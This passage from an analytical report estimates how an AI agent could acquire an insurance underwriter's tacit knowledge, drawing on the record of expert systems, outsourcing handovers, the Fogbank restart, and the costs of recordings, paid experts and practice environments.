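Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, went back to see what had become of the products of this boom. He took a catalogue of commercial systems compiled in 1987, traced many of them by telephone, and asked how they had fared up to 1992. About a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. If the losses came at a steady rate, the share $s$ that survived each year satisfies

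$$s^5 = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad s \approx 0.80$$

so companies gave up on about one working system in five every year.

Gill found that most of these losses happened because users did not take to the systems, the developers left, nobody had planned the move from building to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted, rather than because of poor technical performance or poor returns. His informants may have favoured some of these explanations, since it is easier to blame a reorganisation than to admit that a system gave bad advice. But his survival figure avoids the usual bias of writing up only successes, because the catalogue dated from before the outcomes were known.

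That habit does affect *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, which collected published accounts of 440 systems in use. Many of these systems had cut the time a task took from days to hours or even seconds. Although the survey is good evidence that expert systems could benefit businesses, it is poor evidence of how often they did.

One success resembles what an insurer might want. The drug company Eli Lilly built a system to monitor its fermentation tanks, using the know-how of an employee called Phil. The system handled one recurring judgement, using data that instruments already recorded. According to the company's account, quoted by Gaines, Phil was satisfied within a few weeks that the system's conclusions matched those he would have drawn from the same data. It freed 40 hours of his time a month. When it detected a problem or an uncertain case, it paged Phil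 or an assistant. Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff.

Some of the technology also survived under other names. Companies began to write tax codes or sales policies into ordinary software as "business rules", without calling the result artificial intelligence. An insurer's rating software is likely to contain many such rules.

Some hand-built medical systems have also survived. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain, which a Boston hospital has maintained since the 1980s, with two general language models from March 2024. They used 36 difficult cases that had never been published. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis among its top 25 in 72% of cases, compared with 64% and 58% for the language models. With so few cases,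 the differences were not statistically significant. Some of DXplain's misses came from gaps and errors in its entries. In one case, its entry for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, treated the patient's three weeks of pain as stronger evidence against that diagnosis than it should have.

DXplain's builders had spent four decades writing more than 2,680 disease profiles. The language models performed nearly as well as DXplain without any hand-written profiles, and newer models are much stronger. But medicine has an enormous published literature, which an insurer's private judgement lacks.

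### Which causes of failure remain

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that interviews were bound to fail. In *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and gradually leave them behind, until as experts they respond to a situation by recognizing its similarity to others they have met. If an engineer presses an expert for rules, they argued, she will recall the ones she used as a trainee, and a program built from those will be competent at best.

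Dreyfus seems to have been right about broad judgement but too pessimistic about bounded tasks where people can check the answers. INTERNIST-1 fell well short of the specialists who discussed its test cases. But MYCIN performed about as well as medical faculty on a narrow problem, and XCON was accurate enough for Digital to depend on.

His account of expertise favors systems that learn from examples, because it attributes skill to having met many cases. *Knowledge Engineering* already listed learning from hospital records as an alternative to interviews. The MYCIN team lacked the resources to try it and also faced the problem of identifying which rule in a long chain had caused a wrong answer. Neural network training addresses this problem by calculating how each of the network's internal numbers contributed to the error and adjusting them all. Experts' inability to state their rules therefore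 matters mainly where records are incomplete or where experts have to write grading criteria.

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years among the builders of expert systems from the mid-1980s, traced part of the trouble to the engineers. She found that they thought of knowledge as a substance in an expert's head that they only had to extract. They often relied on a single expert and rarely watched anyone work, so they missed how people get help from colleagues and improvise to keep a workplace going. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry observer's recollections, also lists the assumption that the rules were already in experts' heads as one cause of failure.

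Forsythe's criticism applies almost unchanged to training on examples. A developer who records one underwriter's screen will miss a colleague across the desk telling her that the broker had lost his best account manager.

Clashes between rules took up a surprising amount of the builders' time. The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but experts wanted to see similar rules before they chose a certainty factor. Sometimes they set the numbers with the program's internal cut-off in mind. MYCIN ignored any conclusion whose combined certainty was 0.2 or less, and two rules of 0.1 each combine to

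$$0.1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.19$$

which just misses. Where experts organised the subject differently, the team found no technical way to reconcile them and appointed a "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent.

A neural network doesn't need anyone to reconcile its rules, but it still learns from examples that may contain disagreements. If two underwriters would price the same restaurant differently, it may learn a price in between that neither would accept. Somebody at the insurer still has to decide whose judgement counts. Giving experts common instructions can reduce their disagreements. Miller reports that clinicians at seven sites each wrote a QMR profile for the same kidney-related abscess, using the same 109 articles and a program that enforced a standard method, and that the results were remarkably similar.

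Knowledge also went out of date, at very different speeds. According to Miller, the known findings for a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year, whereas the best treatments have a half-life of only a few years, which is one reason the Pittsburgh team left treatment out. A 1995 test by Giuse and colleagues is compatible with Miller's figure for findings. Five physicians updated 15 QMR profiles, changing 16% of the entries overall and up to 95% in one profile. At 2% a year, changes of 16% would take eight or nine years to accumulate, and the project systematically reviewed each disease only every five to ten years.

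This cause remains, and learning from examples can make it worse. An engineer can delete an obsolete rule, but a model trained on five years of files has also learned from decisions made under guidelines the insurer has since withdrawn. If a fraction $c$ of the relevant knowledge changes each year, the share of five-year-old examples that still reflect current practice is about $(1-c)^5$. This share is 90% at a change rate of 2%, and 3% at XCON's rate of about half. The second figure is probably too low, because Digital's staff may have been changing many of the same rules repeatedly. New files also arrive without further interviews, so updating should take less work than it did for XCON.

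The managerial causes in Gill's survey don't depend on how a system acquires its knowledge, so they apply fully to AI agents. An insurer may lose interest in a project after the executive sponsoring it leaves, whether the developer is collecting rules or recordings.

Liability is harder to assess because it is not among the main reasons Gill found for dropping commercial systems, so forecasters have no historical rate for it. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that doctors were wary, for legal reasons, of prescribing a drug without understanding why it was appropriate. MYCIN could at least display the rules behind its advice, but Feldman and colleagues point out that language models typically cannot explain their answers in that way. Liability is more likely to delay an insurer's use of an agent than to stop the agent from learning.

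### Rates to keep and rates to discard

| Rate | Value | Use for an agent that learns from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time to state, enter and test one rule | 1–4 hours | Keep for written instructions and grading criteria |
| Growth in the number of rules after first use | About eightfold in seven years (XCON) | Keep as a warning about early counts |
| Knowledge that changes each year | 1–3% (disease findings) to about 50% (XCON's rules) | Keep, choosing a figure for each task |
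| Working systems abandoned each year | About 20% | Keep as a rough guide to firms losing interest |
| Time to draft a disease profile from the literature | 2–4 weeks | Discard |
| Person-years for a whole knowledge base | 50 (INTERNIST-1/QMR) to over 1,000 (Cyc) | Discard |

The last two rates measure people doing work that language models now do. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, for instance, language models produced the disease profiles, and two experts graded the profiles for a sample of four diseases. A forecaster also shouldn't multiply hours per rule by a guess at the number of rules behind an underwriter's judgement from cases, because nobody will write those rules.

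The hourly rate is still useful for estimating how long it takes to capture rules that experts can state. At one to four hours each, the 50 to 70 rules in the earlier underwriting example would take 50 to 280 hours, or about one to seven weeks of full-time work. XCON's growth suggests planning for several more rounds once the agent handles real submissions. The abandonment rate matters more for a long project. If an insurer is no more committed than the companies in Gill's survey, a two-year project has only about a 64% chance of keeping its sponsor to the end.

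## What outsourcing showed about handing work to newcomers

Outsourcing moves whole jobs, whereas most expert systems handled one kind of decision. A company (the client) pays an outside firm (the vendor) to do work its own staff have been doing, and the vendor's workers usually start out knowing little about the client. They have to reach an acceptable standard on real cases and eventually manage without the original staff. An AI agent has to do much the same, so these transitions can provide base rates, meaning figures for how long similar efforts took and what they cost.

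*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) examines six projects that a large German bank had given to Indian vendors. It draws on 27 interviews, most of them about two hours long, with the bank's managers and team members and with vendors' staff. Three projects built software and three maintained it. Maintenance resembles underwriting in that requests keep arriving and handling them takes local knowledge.

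### From inventory to handover

A transition starts with an inventory of the tasks, systems and people involved. This can be hard because the client may no longer know everything its staff and software do. The bank's current-account system was more than 25 years old and applied business rules that the business unit had forgotten. The documentation was enormous but still had gaps. Managers had expected the vendor to recover the rules by running analysis tools on the program, but the vendor's staff needed constant help from the bank. An insurer with old rating software could have similar problems.

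The next phase consists of documents and training. In the bank's projects, three to nine of the vendor's people came to Germany for it. The manager of one maintenance project guessed that 60% of the knowledge was on paper and the rest in people's heads. Attempts to explain the rest often failed without anyone noticing, because newcomers found it hard to say they hadn't understood. Interviewees attributed this to Indian working culture, though new people anywhere may be reluctant to look ignorant in front of a client. The bank's staff learned to make the newcomers explain the material back.

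Shadowing means learning a job by watching the person who does it, then doing it under that person's supervision. In the watching stage, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2016), someone from the vendor sits beside the employee and records her work in handwritten notes, tape recordings and a screenshot at every click. One accountant said the young man who shadowed her seemed to have no special knowledge of accounting and took a while to learn what she did. His notes and screenshots were close to what AI developers call demonstrations.

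In the supervised half, newcomers handle real work and the client's staff check it. *Learning Software Maintenance Tasks in Offshoring Projects* (Krancher and Dibbern, 2012) compared several cases and found that newcomers learned best from real maintenance requests that were moderately demanding. The paper attributes this to cognitive load, the amount of new material a person has to hold in mind at once. The load depended on the task's complexity, how fully it was specified, the supporting information that came with it and the expertise of the vendor's on-site coordinator. A trainee underwriter might therefore start with a simple renewal and a colleague's notes, then do similar cases without the notes. For a similar reason, reinforcement learning needs tasks the model can sometimes complete.

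Somebody also has to choose these tasks. Krancher (2013), in a dissertation on software maintenance, argues that newcomers may be unable or afraid to direct their own learning early on. He suggests that the client direct it at first and then gradually step back. He also favours passing on knowledge through people rather than documents when the software is at least moderately complex and specific to the client.

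At handover, most of the vendor's team goes home and the client's experts return to other work or leave. Some knowledge can be lost then, even if the training went well. One of the bank's vendors sent experienced staff to take over the work, then replaced them with less experienced local people, so the work was handed over twice.

Service often gets worse after work is outsourced. In five of the six projects, the vendor's work fell short of the quality the bank expected, and the bank's own staff made up the difference. Under the business case for the current-account project, the vendor was supposed to do 60% of the work. A manager on the business side said the vendor did 30% and the bank did 70%. On another project, the manager needed three more people to coordinate with vendor staff in Germany, at a cost of about €600,000.

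An insurer could make the same mistake with an agent. If senior underwriters spend hours correcting its quotes, the agent may appear to do the job while they supply the knowledge it lacks. A forecaster would need to count those hours before concluding that the developer has captured any tacit knowledge.

### Why some transfers cost more than others

The bank had not tracked how many hours its staff spent helping vendors, so Dibbern and colleagues used interviews to rate each project's extra cost as high, medium or low. This cost covered the client's effort in writing specifications and designs, transferring knowledge, coordinating the work and checking it. They also rated how much client-specific knowledge each project needed.

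| Project | Client-specific knowledge needed | Extra cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payments platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's customised payments software | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintaining systems for corporate customers' access | Medium | Low |
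| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Projects that needed more local knowledge generally cost the bank more. The customer-access project cost less than expected for the local knowledge it needed, because the vendor's project leader and a colleague had already worked on related systems at the bank. The vendor rebuilding the current-account system had also worked for the bank, but on very different projects, and that experience saved little. An agent that has learned property insurance at one insurer may therefore learn liability insurance there faster, but only to the extent that the two departments share systems and habits.

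Six projects at one company cannot give a forecaster a reliable multiplier. The ratings of cost and of local knowledge also came from the same interviews, so an interviewee who was fed up with a project may have exaggerated both. However, the interviews count against lack of effort as an explanation. The bank's staff mostly thought the vendors' people were motivated and working hard, though they complained that the vendors sent inexperienced people and moved them around too often. The main trouble was that the vendors' people did not understand the bank's requirements.

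A much larger survey, *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996), reached a similar conclusion. Szulanski studied why good practices fail to spread between units of the same company. He collected 271 questionnaires from units that had a practice, units that wanted it and third parties, covering 122 transfers in eight companies. The questions covered nine possible obstacles, as well as difficulties at four stages: deciding on the transfer, preparing for it, getting from first use to satisfactory results, and making the practice routine. He also asked about delays, overspending and disappointment with the result.

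To relate the two sets of answers, Szulanski used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted total of the obstacles $X$ and the weighted total of the difficulties $Y$ that move together most closely:

$$R = \max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(a^{\top}X,\ b^{\top}Y)$$

He obtained $R = 0.87$, so the two totals shared about three-quarters of their variation ($0.87^2 \approx 0.76$). The weights in $a$ indicate how much each obstacle contributed. The largest, 0.53, was for lack of absorptive capacity, which means the receiving unit did not already know enough to use the new knowledge. The weight was 0.34 for causal ambiguity, where people cannot say exactly why a practice works, and 0.33 for a distant or laborious relationship between the units. Lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18 for the receiving unit and 0.05 for the source, although managers usually blame motivation.

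These weights are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, although a second analysis of 142 ranked the same three obstacles highest. The sample included few abandoned transfers, and the companies had volunteered because they considered sharing practices important. The source's motivation may matter more when employers have asked workers to train their replacements.

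Causal ambiguity is the obstacle that bears most directly on tacit knowledge. *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (Zander and Kogut, 1995) examined how soon manufacturers moved production of new products to other countries, and found that they did so sooner when the know-how was easier to write down and easier to teach. This is compatible with Krancher's preference for people over documents. The finding concerns how easily know-how can be written down, so it does not follow that an insurer can speed up the transfer of an underwriter's judgement by insisting that she write a manual.

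The cost of transferring know-how varies so widely that an average is of limited use. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what companies spent to move manufacturing know-how between plants in different countries in 26 projects. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, reports that transfer took between 2% and 59% of total project cost, with an average of 19%. These costs covered passing on and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedure, but not the knowledge already contained in blueprints and machines. An office has no production line to install, so the percentage should not go into an underwriting budget. But the roughly thirtyfold range is a good reason to distrust any single allowance for "knowledge transfer" in a project plan.

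### Fogbank, when the experts had already left

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads, had to relearn how to make a material code-named Fogbank. It needed more Fogbank to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains why this was difficult. The plant that made Fogbank in the 1980s had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had since retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

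The agency recognised the danger in 2000 and made a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute material. It carried out little of this as intended. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because other programmes needed the money, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Partly because of a dispute over safety rules, the new plant opened about a year late, leaving half the planned time for relearning.

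In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008 rather than September 2007. GAO put the overrun at $69 million:

- $22 million went on solving the production problems.
- $23 million went on developing the substitute after all.
- $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

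Less than a third of the overrun was therefore spent directly on getting Fogbank production to work. The original plan allowed 30 months from opening the plant in March 2005 to finishing the first warhead. The plant opened around March 2006, and the first warhead followed about 30 months later. The agency's estimate of the time needed to relear​n and restart production was roughly right, although meeting it took an emergency effort. GAO also observed that the year's delay matched the plant's late opening.

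The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press reports that blamed the problems on lost expertise, and argued that the audit showed bad management. The agency said, in an account the Center also published, that retirements had complicated the restart. Both can be right, because the loss of experienced staff and records made a long relearning period necessary, and poor management then used up half of it.

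The agency says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, commenting on a Los Alamos article about the recovery, identifies an impurity as the key to the problem. People can easily leave an impurity out of a process record if nobody at the time knows that it matters. In underwriting, the equivalent might be a phone call that an experienced underwriter always makes before quoting. The insurer can discover that call only if it records her work before she retires.

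### How much of the time is learning

None of these studies gives the average length of an ordinary office transition, so we have to use durations from different kinds of work. Collins's case of the sapphire physicists, discussed earlier, is a useful comparison because he recorded both the elapsed time and the time the physicists worked together.

| Work | What the time covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
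| Measuring vibrations in sapphire | First visit to a successful repeat | About a year, including three weeks side by side |
| Practices shared within a company | First use to satisfactory results | Usually within eight months |
| Maintaining a bank's payments software | A consultant's time to learn the application | 6–12 months, still well short of a ten-year veteran |
| Making Fogbank again | Opening the plant to the first refurbished warhead | About 30 months |

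The second figure is an inference. Szulanski gathered his answers four to eight months after each unit first used a practice. At least 211 of the 271 questionnaires had usable answers about difficulties that came after satisfactory results, which suggests that most units had reached satisfactory results by then. The software figure comes from one bank employee's remark about what a consultant could learn. An insurer that has outsourced work before can get better figures from its own files by comparing the handover date in each contract with the month when the vendor first met the agreed service standard.

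In the sapphire case, working side by side took up only about 6% of the year. The rest included travel, other duties and failed attempts. Learning often comes in rounds like this because people cannot tell beforehand what they will need to know. Von Hippel describes a study of 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers had to travel between the factory and their laboratory, two to three hours apart by car, about twice for each fault and up to seven times for the worst.

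A simple model separates learning from waiting:

$$T = c + kw + \frac{H}{h}$$

Here $c$ is the time needed for contracts and access, $k$ the number of times the work stops to wait for an answer or a visit, $w$ the average wait, $H$ the hours of experts' attention the newcomer needs, and $h$ the hours a week the experts can spare. The newcomer practises alone between sessions.

Suppose a newcomer to underwriting needs 90 hours of an expert's attention, about as much as the physicists' last week together. The other numbers here are invented. Contracts and access take 13 weeks, the work stops four times for two weeks each, and the underwriter can spare five hours a week. The transition then takes

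$$13 + (4 \times 2) + \frac{90}{5} = 39 \text{ weeks}$$

The 90 hours would fill little more than two working weeks, but the transition lasts nine months. If the insurer gave the underwriter ten hours a week for teaching, it would shorten the transition by nine weeks, the same as if the newcomer needed half as much help. Much of the time planned for learning may therefore be spent waiting for a busy expert.

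Money can buy some of this time back. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on 20 international projects to estimate how much more a company had to pay to set up a plant abroad sooner. He expressed the result as an elasticity,

$$\varepsilon = -\frac{\Delta C / C}{\Delta t / t}$$

which is the percentage increase in cost $C$ for each 1% cut in time $t$. With an elasticity of 1, finishing 10% sooner would cost about 10% more. Haste generally did cost more. For an insurer, the price would be temporary cover for the underwriters who are teaching. But paying for cover does nothing about access, which can take up staff time even after everyone has signed the contract. On one of the bank's maintenance projects, every new coordinator brought what a team member called "an incredible amount of administrative work" to arrange passwords and access to systems.

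### How an agent differs from a new hire

A vendor's trainee already knows how offices work, can pick up the phone, and usually learns a new form after seeing a few completed ones. A language model has been trained on far more text about insurance than the trainee has read, which should help if absorptive capacity matters as much as Szulanski found. But the model may need many more examples than the trainee does, so a forecaster can't assume that three months of recordings would teach an agent what three months of shadowing teach a person.

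On the other hand, a trainee can sit beside only one person at a time, while a developer can record a whole department. If an underwriter meets a certain kind of unusual submission $r$ times a month, recording $n$ underwriters for $m$ months should capture about $nmr$ examples. If each underwriter meets one every two months, a trainee who shadows one of them for three months will probably see one or two, while recording 40 underwriters for a single month would yield about 20. Recording more people doesn't help with events that happen on fixed dates. If most large accounts renew in January, a developer who begins recording in February will have to wait until the following January to capture most of those renewals.

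A trained agent can be used in any number of places at once, and its knowledge isn't lost through staff turnover. The bank's experience shows why that could be useful. On the billing project, one of the vendor's key people acquired valuable knowledge and then left for good. On other projects, the same things had to be explained again to each replacement. If a developer retires the model an agent runs on, the developer can use the stored recordings to train the next one.

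The bank's hardest project, however, had high extra costs even though staff turnover was low. The vendor rebuilding the current-account system lost only 7% to 8% of its staff a year, compared with an Indian average of about 30%, according to its own project manager. When staff stay, the client doesn't have to teach the job again, but somebody still has to teach it the first time. Copies of an agent have the same limitation, since each new insurer would have to provide its own local knowledge.

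These differences affect some stages of a transition much more than others:

| Stage | What takes the time | Likely effect of using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and access | Almost entirely waiting | Little saving, and perhaps a longer security review |
| Inventory | Finding forgotten rules and exceptions | Some saving, because the agent can read old files quickly |
| Documents and training | Learning, and finding experts' time to explain | Large saving on documents, less on explanations |
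| Watching experts | Waiting for enough varied cases | Large saving if many workers agree to recording |
| Supervised work | Practice, and waiting for reviewers | Faster practice, but reviewers' time still sets a limit |
| Handover and the dip in service | Discovering and repairing what the newcomer missed | The insurer can find many faults beforehand by comparing the agent's decisions with its underwriters' on the same live cases |

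Companies also choose which jobs to outsource, so the record probably makes underwriting look easier to hand over than it is. Von Hippel cites a study of three American contract research firms between 1900 and 1940, which found that most of their projects needed relatively little knowledge specific to the client. If companies still choose in the same way, published accounts of handovers will include too few jobs like assessing an unusual risk. The insurance work that Carrier Management mentions fits this pattern. Its examples include updating underwriting files and entering claims information, but not deciding whom to insure. The bank's current-account system is a better guide than its web portal to handing over an underwriter's judgement and local knowledge.

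## Choosing between recordings, paid experts and practice environments

An outsourcing vendor's trainee learns by sitting beside the person who does the job. An AI developer can get the same know-how by recording people at work, paying experts to write teaching material, or building a simulated office where an agent can practise. Most developers will use all three methods. They differ in price and speed, and each misses different things, so a forecaster who looks only at prices may plan to buy plenty of material that lacks the hardest part of the job.

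### Finished files

The cheapest training material is the records a firm already has. A closed underwriting file contains the broker's submission, some emails, the output of the rating software and the final quote. It probably doesn't show that the underwriter first entered a higher price, then lowered it after going back to the claims history and noticing that most of the losses came from a warehouse the customer has since sold.

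To imitate her, a model needs to know what she had in front of her at each step and what she did next. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is everything visible at step $t$, including the earlier steps, $a_t$ is her next action, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that action. A full recording supplies all $T$ terms. A finished file supplies little more than the opening documents and the last action, so a model trained on it learns to guess the price from the submission. That may be good enough for a corner shop. It is risky for an unusual factory, where the right price depends on what she found out along the way.

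Old files are more useful as test questions. The developer gives an agent the submission as it first arrived and compares the agent's quote with the real one. Programmers have already done something similar on a large scale. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a project that began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It kept a change only if the program's maintainers had accepted it, the problem was properly described, and the change came with tests that failed before it was made and passed afterwards. Just under 5% of the changes, 21,336, became usable tasks.

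At the same yield, an insurer with 20,000 closed files would get about 1,000 tasks. But insurance quotes don't come with tests, so senior staff would have to confirm that each original decision was sound. Later claims are a poor test of a single decision because they also depend on chance. A restaurant may burn down in its first month even if the underwriter judged the risk well, or go five years without a fire despite a bad judgment. The insurer also never learns what claims would have come from the businesses it turned away.

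OpenAI, working with the data company Handshake AI, has asked contractors to upload work they did in current or previous jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026), which relays a story by WIRED. Each submission pairs a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the document, spreadsheet or slides the contractor produced in response. OpenAI wants the actual file rather than a summary, though it also accepts realistic invented examples. It says it wants to compare its models with people, but a request paired with a good answer could also be used for training.

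OpenAI tells contractors to remove personal and confidential information first. An intellectual property lawyer told WIRED that this puts a lot of trust in contractors to decide what is confidential. eWeek adds that even a cleaned file may breach an agreement with a former employer. Cleaning also removes much of the local knowledge. If an underwriter deletes the brokers' names and her managers' views on which trades to avoid, the file may still be a good example of underwriting in general, but it will teach an agent little about her firm.

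OpenAI also considered acquiring records from businesses that had shut down, but dropped the idea because it doubted anyone could fully remove the personal information. Computer code is less of a problem. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are already acquiring defunct software startups just to turn their private code into training tasks.

### Recording work in progress

Software on a worker's computer can log every click, keystroke and open window, and a phone system can record her calls. Meta has recorded its own staff's computer use to train AI. The raw log is a long way from a set of demonstrations, and for an underwriter the developer would have to do something like this:

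1. Split the log into cases, since she may have four submissions open at once and answer an email about a fifth.
2. Match calls and emails to the right case.
3. Remove private messages and customers' personal details.
4. Discard cases where a reviewer thinks the decision was bad or an important step is missing.
5. Translate what she did into actions the agent can take, such as clicking at a point on the screen or typing text.

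A recording keeps the order in which a worker does things, along with details such as a price she typed and then deleted. It can also capture steps she doesn't know she takes, such as always opening the claims history before the application form.

A screen recording misses whatever happens away from the screen. Suppose an expert lowers a price after a conversation in the corridor. The recording shows no reason for the change, and a model trained on enough such cases may learn to lower prices without a reason. The developer could recover some of the reasons by replaying the recording to the expert that evening and asking why she lowered the price, but this takes up her time, and experts leave a lot out when they explain themselves.

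The insurer already pays for the work being recorded, so most of the cost of a recorded case is cleaning and checking it. If that takes half an hour at $60 an hour (both figures are invented), a case costs $30. Collection is fast at first because a department handles hundreds of ordinary renewals in a few weeks. It slows once the developer has enough of these and is waiting for cases from unusual factories.

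Companies that make office software may be able to collect data on how people work without installing anything. Kourabi and Patel say that Cursor and Windsurf, which sell programming tools, can train competitive models of their own because they have good data from their users. They expect Google to do the same eventually with Docs and Sheets, and think both internal politics and technology are holding it back. The maker of a widely used insurance rating program might likewise have logs from dozens of insurers, which it could use with their permission.

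### What experts write

A developer that cannot get recordings can pay professionals to produce examples. According to Kourabi and Patel, these contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify how to score an attempt, and sometimes grade the model's answers. Their contracts typically last at least three months.

An underwriting expert might invent a submission from a furniture maker, with a claims history that leaves out two years and a mention of a new spray-painting booth on page nine. She would then write her own quote and a rubric. The rubric might award points for asking about the missing years, noticing the booth, and referring the case upward if the broker cannot say how the booth is ventilated. An invented file raises no confidentiality problem, but it contains only the problems she thought to include, and real submissions have others she would not expect.

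The best-documented project of this kind is OpenAI's Project Mercury, which collected financial models from former investment bankers. El Chmouri (2025) reported on the project for Bloomberg in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, using documents and a person familiar with the work. More than 100 people were taking part, including former employees of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and current MBA students. Applicants had a 20-minute chatbot interview, then a test on financial statements, then a modelling test.

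OpenAI paid the contractors $150 an hour to write a request in simple terms and build the matching Excel model for deals such as restructurings and stock-market flotations. It expected each person to produce one model a week. A reviewer sent comments, and the contractor fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. At that rate, 100 people would produce about 5,000 models a year.

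The bankers also had to follow the industry's formatting habits, including the width of margins and the use of italics for percentages. Experienced people seldom think to mention such rules, but a reviewer enforces them because a financial model that breaks them looks wrong. Reviews may therefore have captured unspoken knowledge that the instructions left out.

Project Mercury probably captured much less of how a junior banker deals with other people. El Chmouri describes analysts receiving a steady stream of requests for changes, and then for changes to those changes. A contractor working alone from a request she wrote herself cannot show how an analyst interprets a vague comment from a particular boss. The same problem arises when an underwriter invents both the broker's email and the reply to it.

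Experts can convey some judgement without explaining it, by choosing between two pieces of work. OpenAI used such choices in GDPval, a test made of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compared a model's work with a professional's. A developer can turn many choices of this kind into a grader by fitting a score $r$ to each answer so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

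If quote A scores one point more than quote B, experts should prefer quote A about 73% of the time. An underwriter can choose between two quotes in a few minutes without having to explain what was wrong with the worse one. But then the developer can't tell why she preferred the other, and the fitted score may reward tidy prose.

### The companies that supply experts

AI developers hire many of these experts through a few specialist companies. Pay varies widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting from October, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) gives a general rate for professionals of $100 an hour or more. Advertisements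 tend to quote the top of the range, so average pay is probably lower.

Developers who hire experts through a supplier pay more than the experts receive. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the suppliers' gross margins at 30% to 40% in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*. If the rest goes to the experts, an hour at wage $w$ costs the developer $w/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. An expert who earns $150 an hour would then cost about $215 to $250 an hour.

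| Supplier | Reported size | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | More than $4 million a day in pay, to 30,000 contractors (August 2026) | Pay is the company's figure |
| Mercor | More than five million experts in its network (November 2026) | Company figure |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances |
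| Surge | $1.2 billion a year in revenue, with about 50,000 contractors | Outside estimates for 2024 and 2025 |
| micro1 | $300 million a year in revenue (April 2026) | Outside estimate |

The daily pay comes from The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The size of the network comes from *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which Mercor's chief executive announces that investors have valued the company at $20 billion. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* is the source for Handshake. The other estimates are Sacra's, and the number of Surge's contractors comes from Sacra's *Surge AI*.

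The daily figure suggests that well under 1% of the five million experts are at work on a given day, although Foody writes as if all of them were earning money from training AI. It also works out at about $133 per contractor, less than an hour and a half's pay at $100 an hour. Most of this work is evidently part-time, so a forecast that counts 30,000 contractors as 30,000 full-time staff would overstate how much work is being done.

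The industry is nonetheless growing very fast. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that Mercor was paying out more than $2 million a day when investors valued it at $10 billion. Both figures have since doubled. A developer that needs 50 underwriters can probably find them within weeks, but it should allow for losing a supplier. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, until then one of the biggest suppliers, several of Meta's competitors stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting.

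Experts also become less productive as models improve. *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) describes a Mercor project in which 100 people looked for an AI agent's mistakes and wrote rubrics to catch them. At first everyone found mistakes easily, but six months later only 20 still could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set it tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, after which all 100 could contribute again.

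Foody's company sells this labour, and he offers the story as evidence that demand for it will last. The story also shows how the price per task can rise while hourly pay stays the same. Paying someone $100 an hour to write one model answer to a ten-hour task costs at least $1,000, before anyone has written a rubric or checked the result.

### How a practice environment works

Demonstrations and model answers show an agent what good work looks like, while a training environment lets it attempt the work itself, thousands of times if necessary. In an early 2026 piece for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments, nine through calls and the rest in writing. They describe the piece as informal, and several of their sources sell environments, but it is unusually specific about prices in an industry that discloses little.

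An environment determines what the agent can see, what it can do and what happens as a result. For underwriting, it might contain a copy of the rating program, an email inbox, a folder of guidelines and some invented customers. A task adds an instruction, such as "deal with this morning's submission from the broker", and a grader. When the agent stops, the grader checks what has changed, for example whether there is a quote in the system, whether the price is within 5% of the expert's, and whether the agent emailed the broker about the missing claims. The software then resets everything so that the agent can try again.

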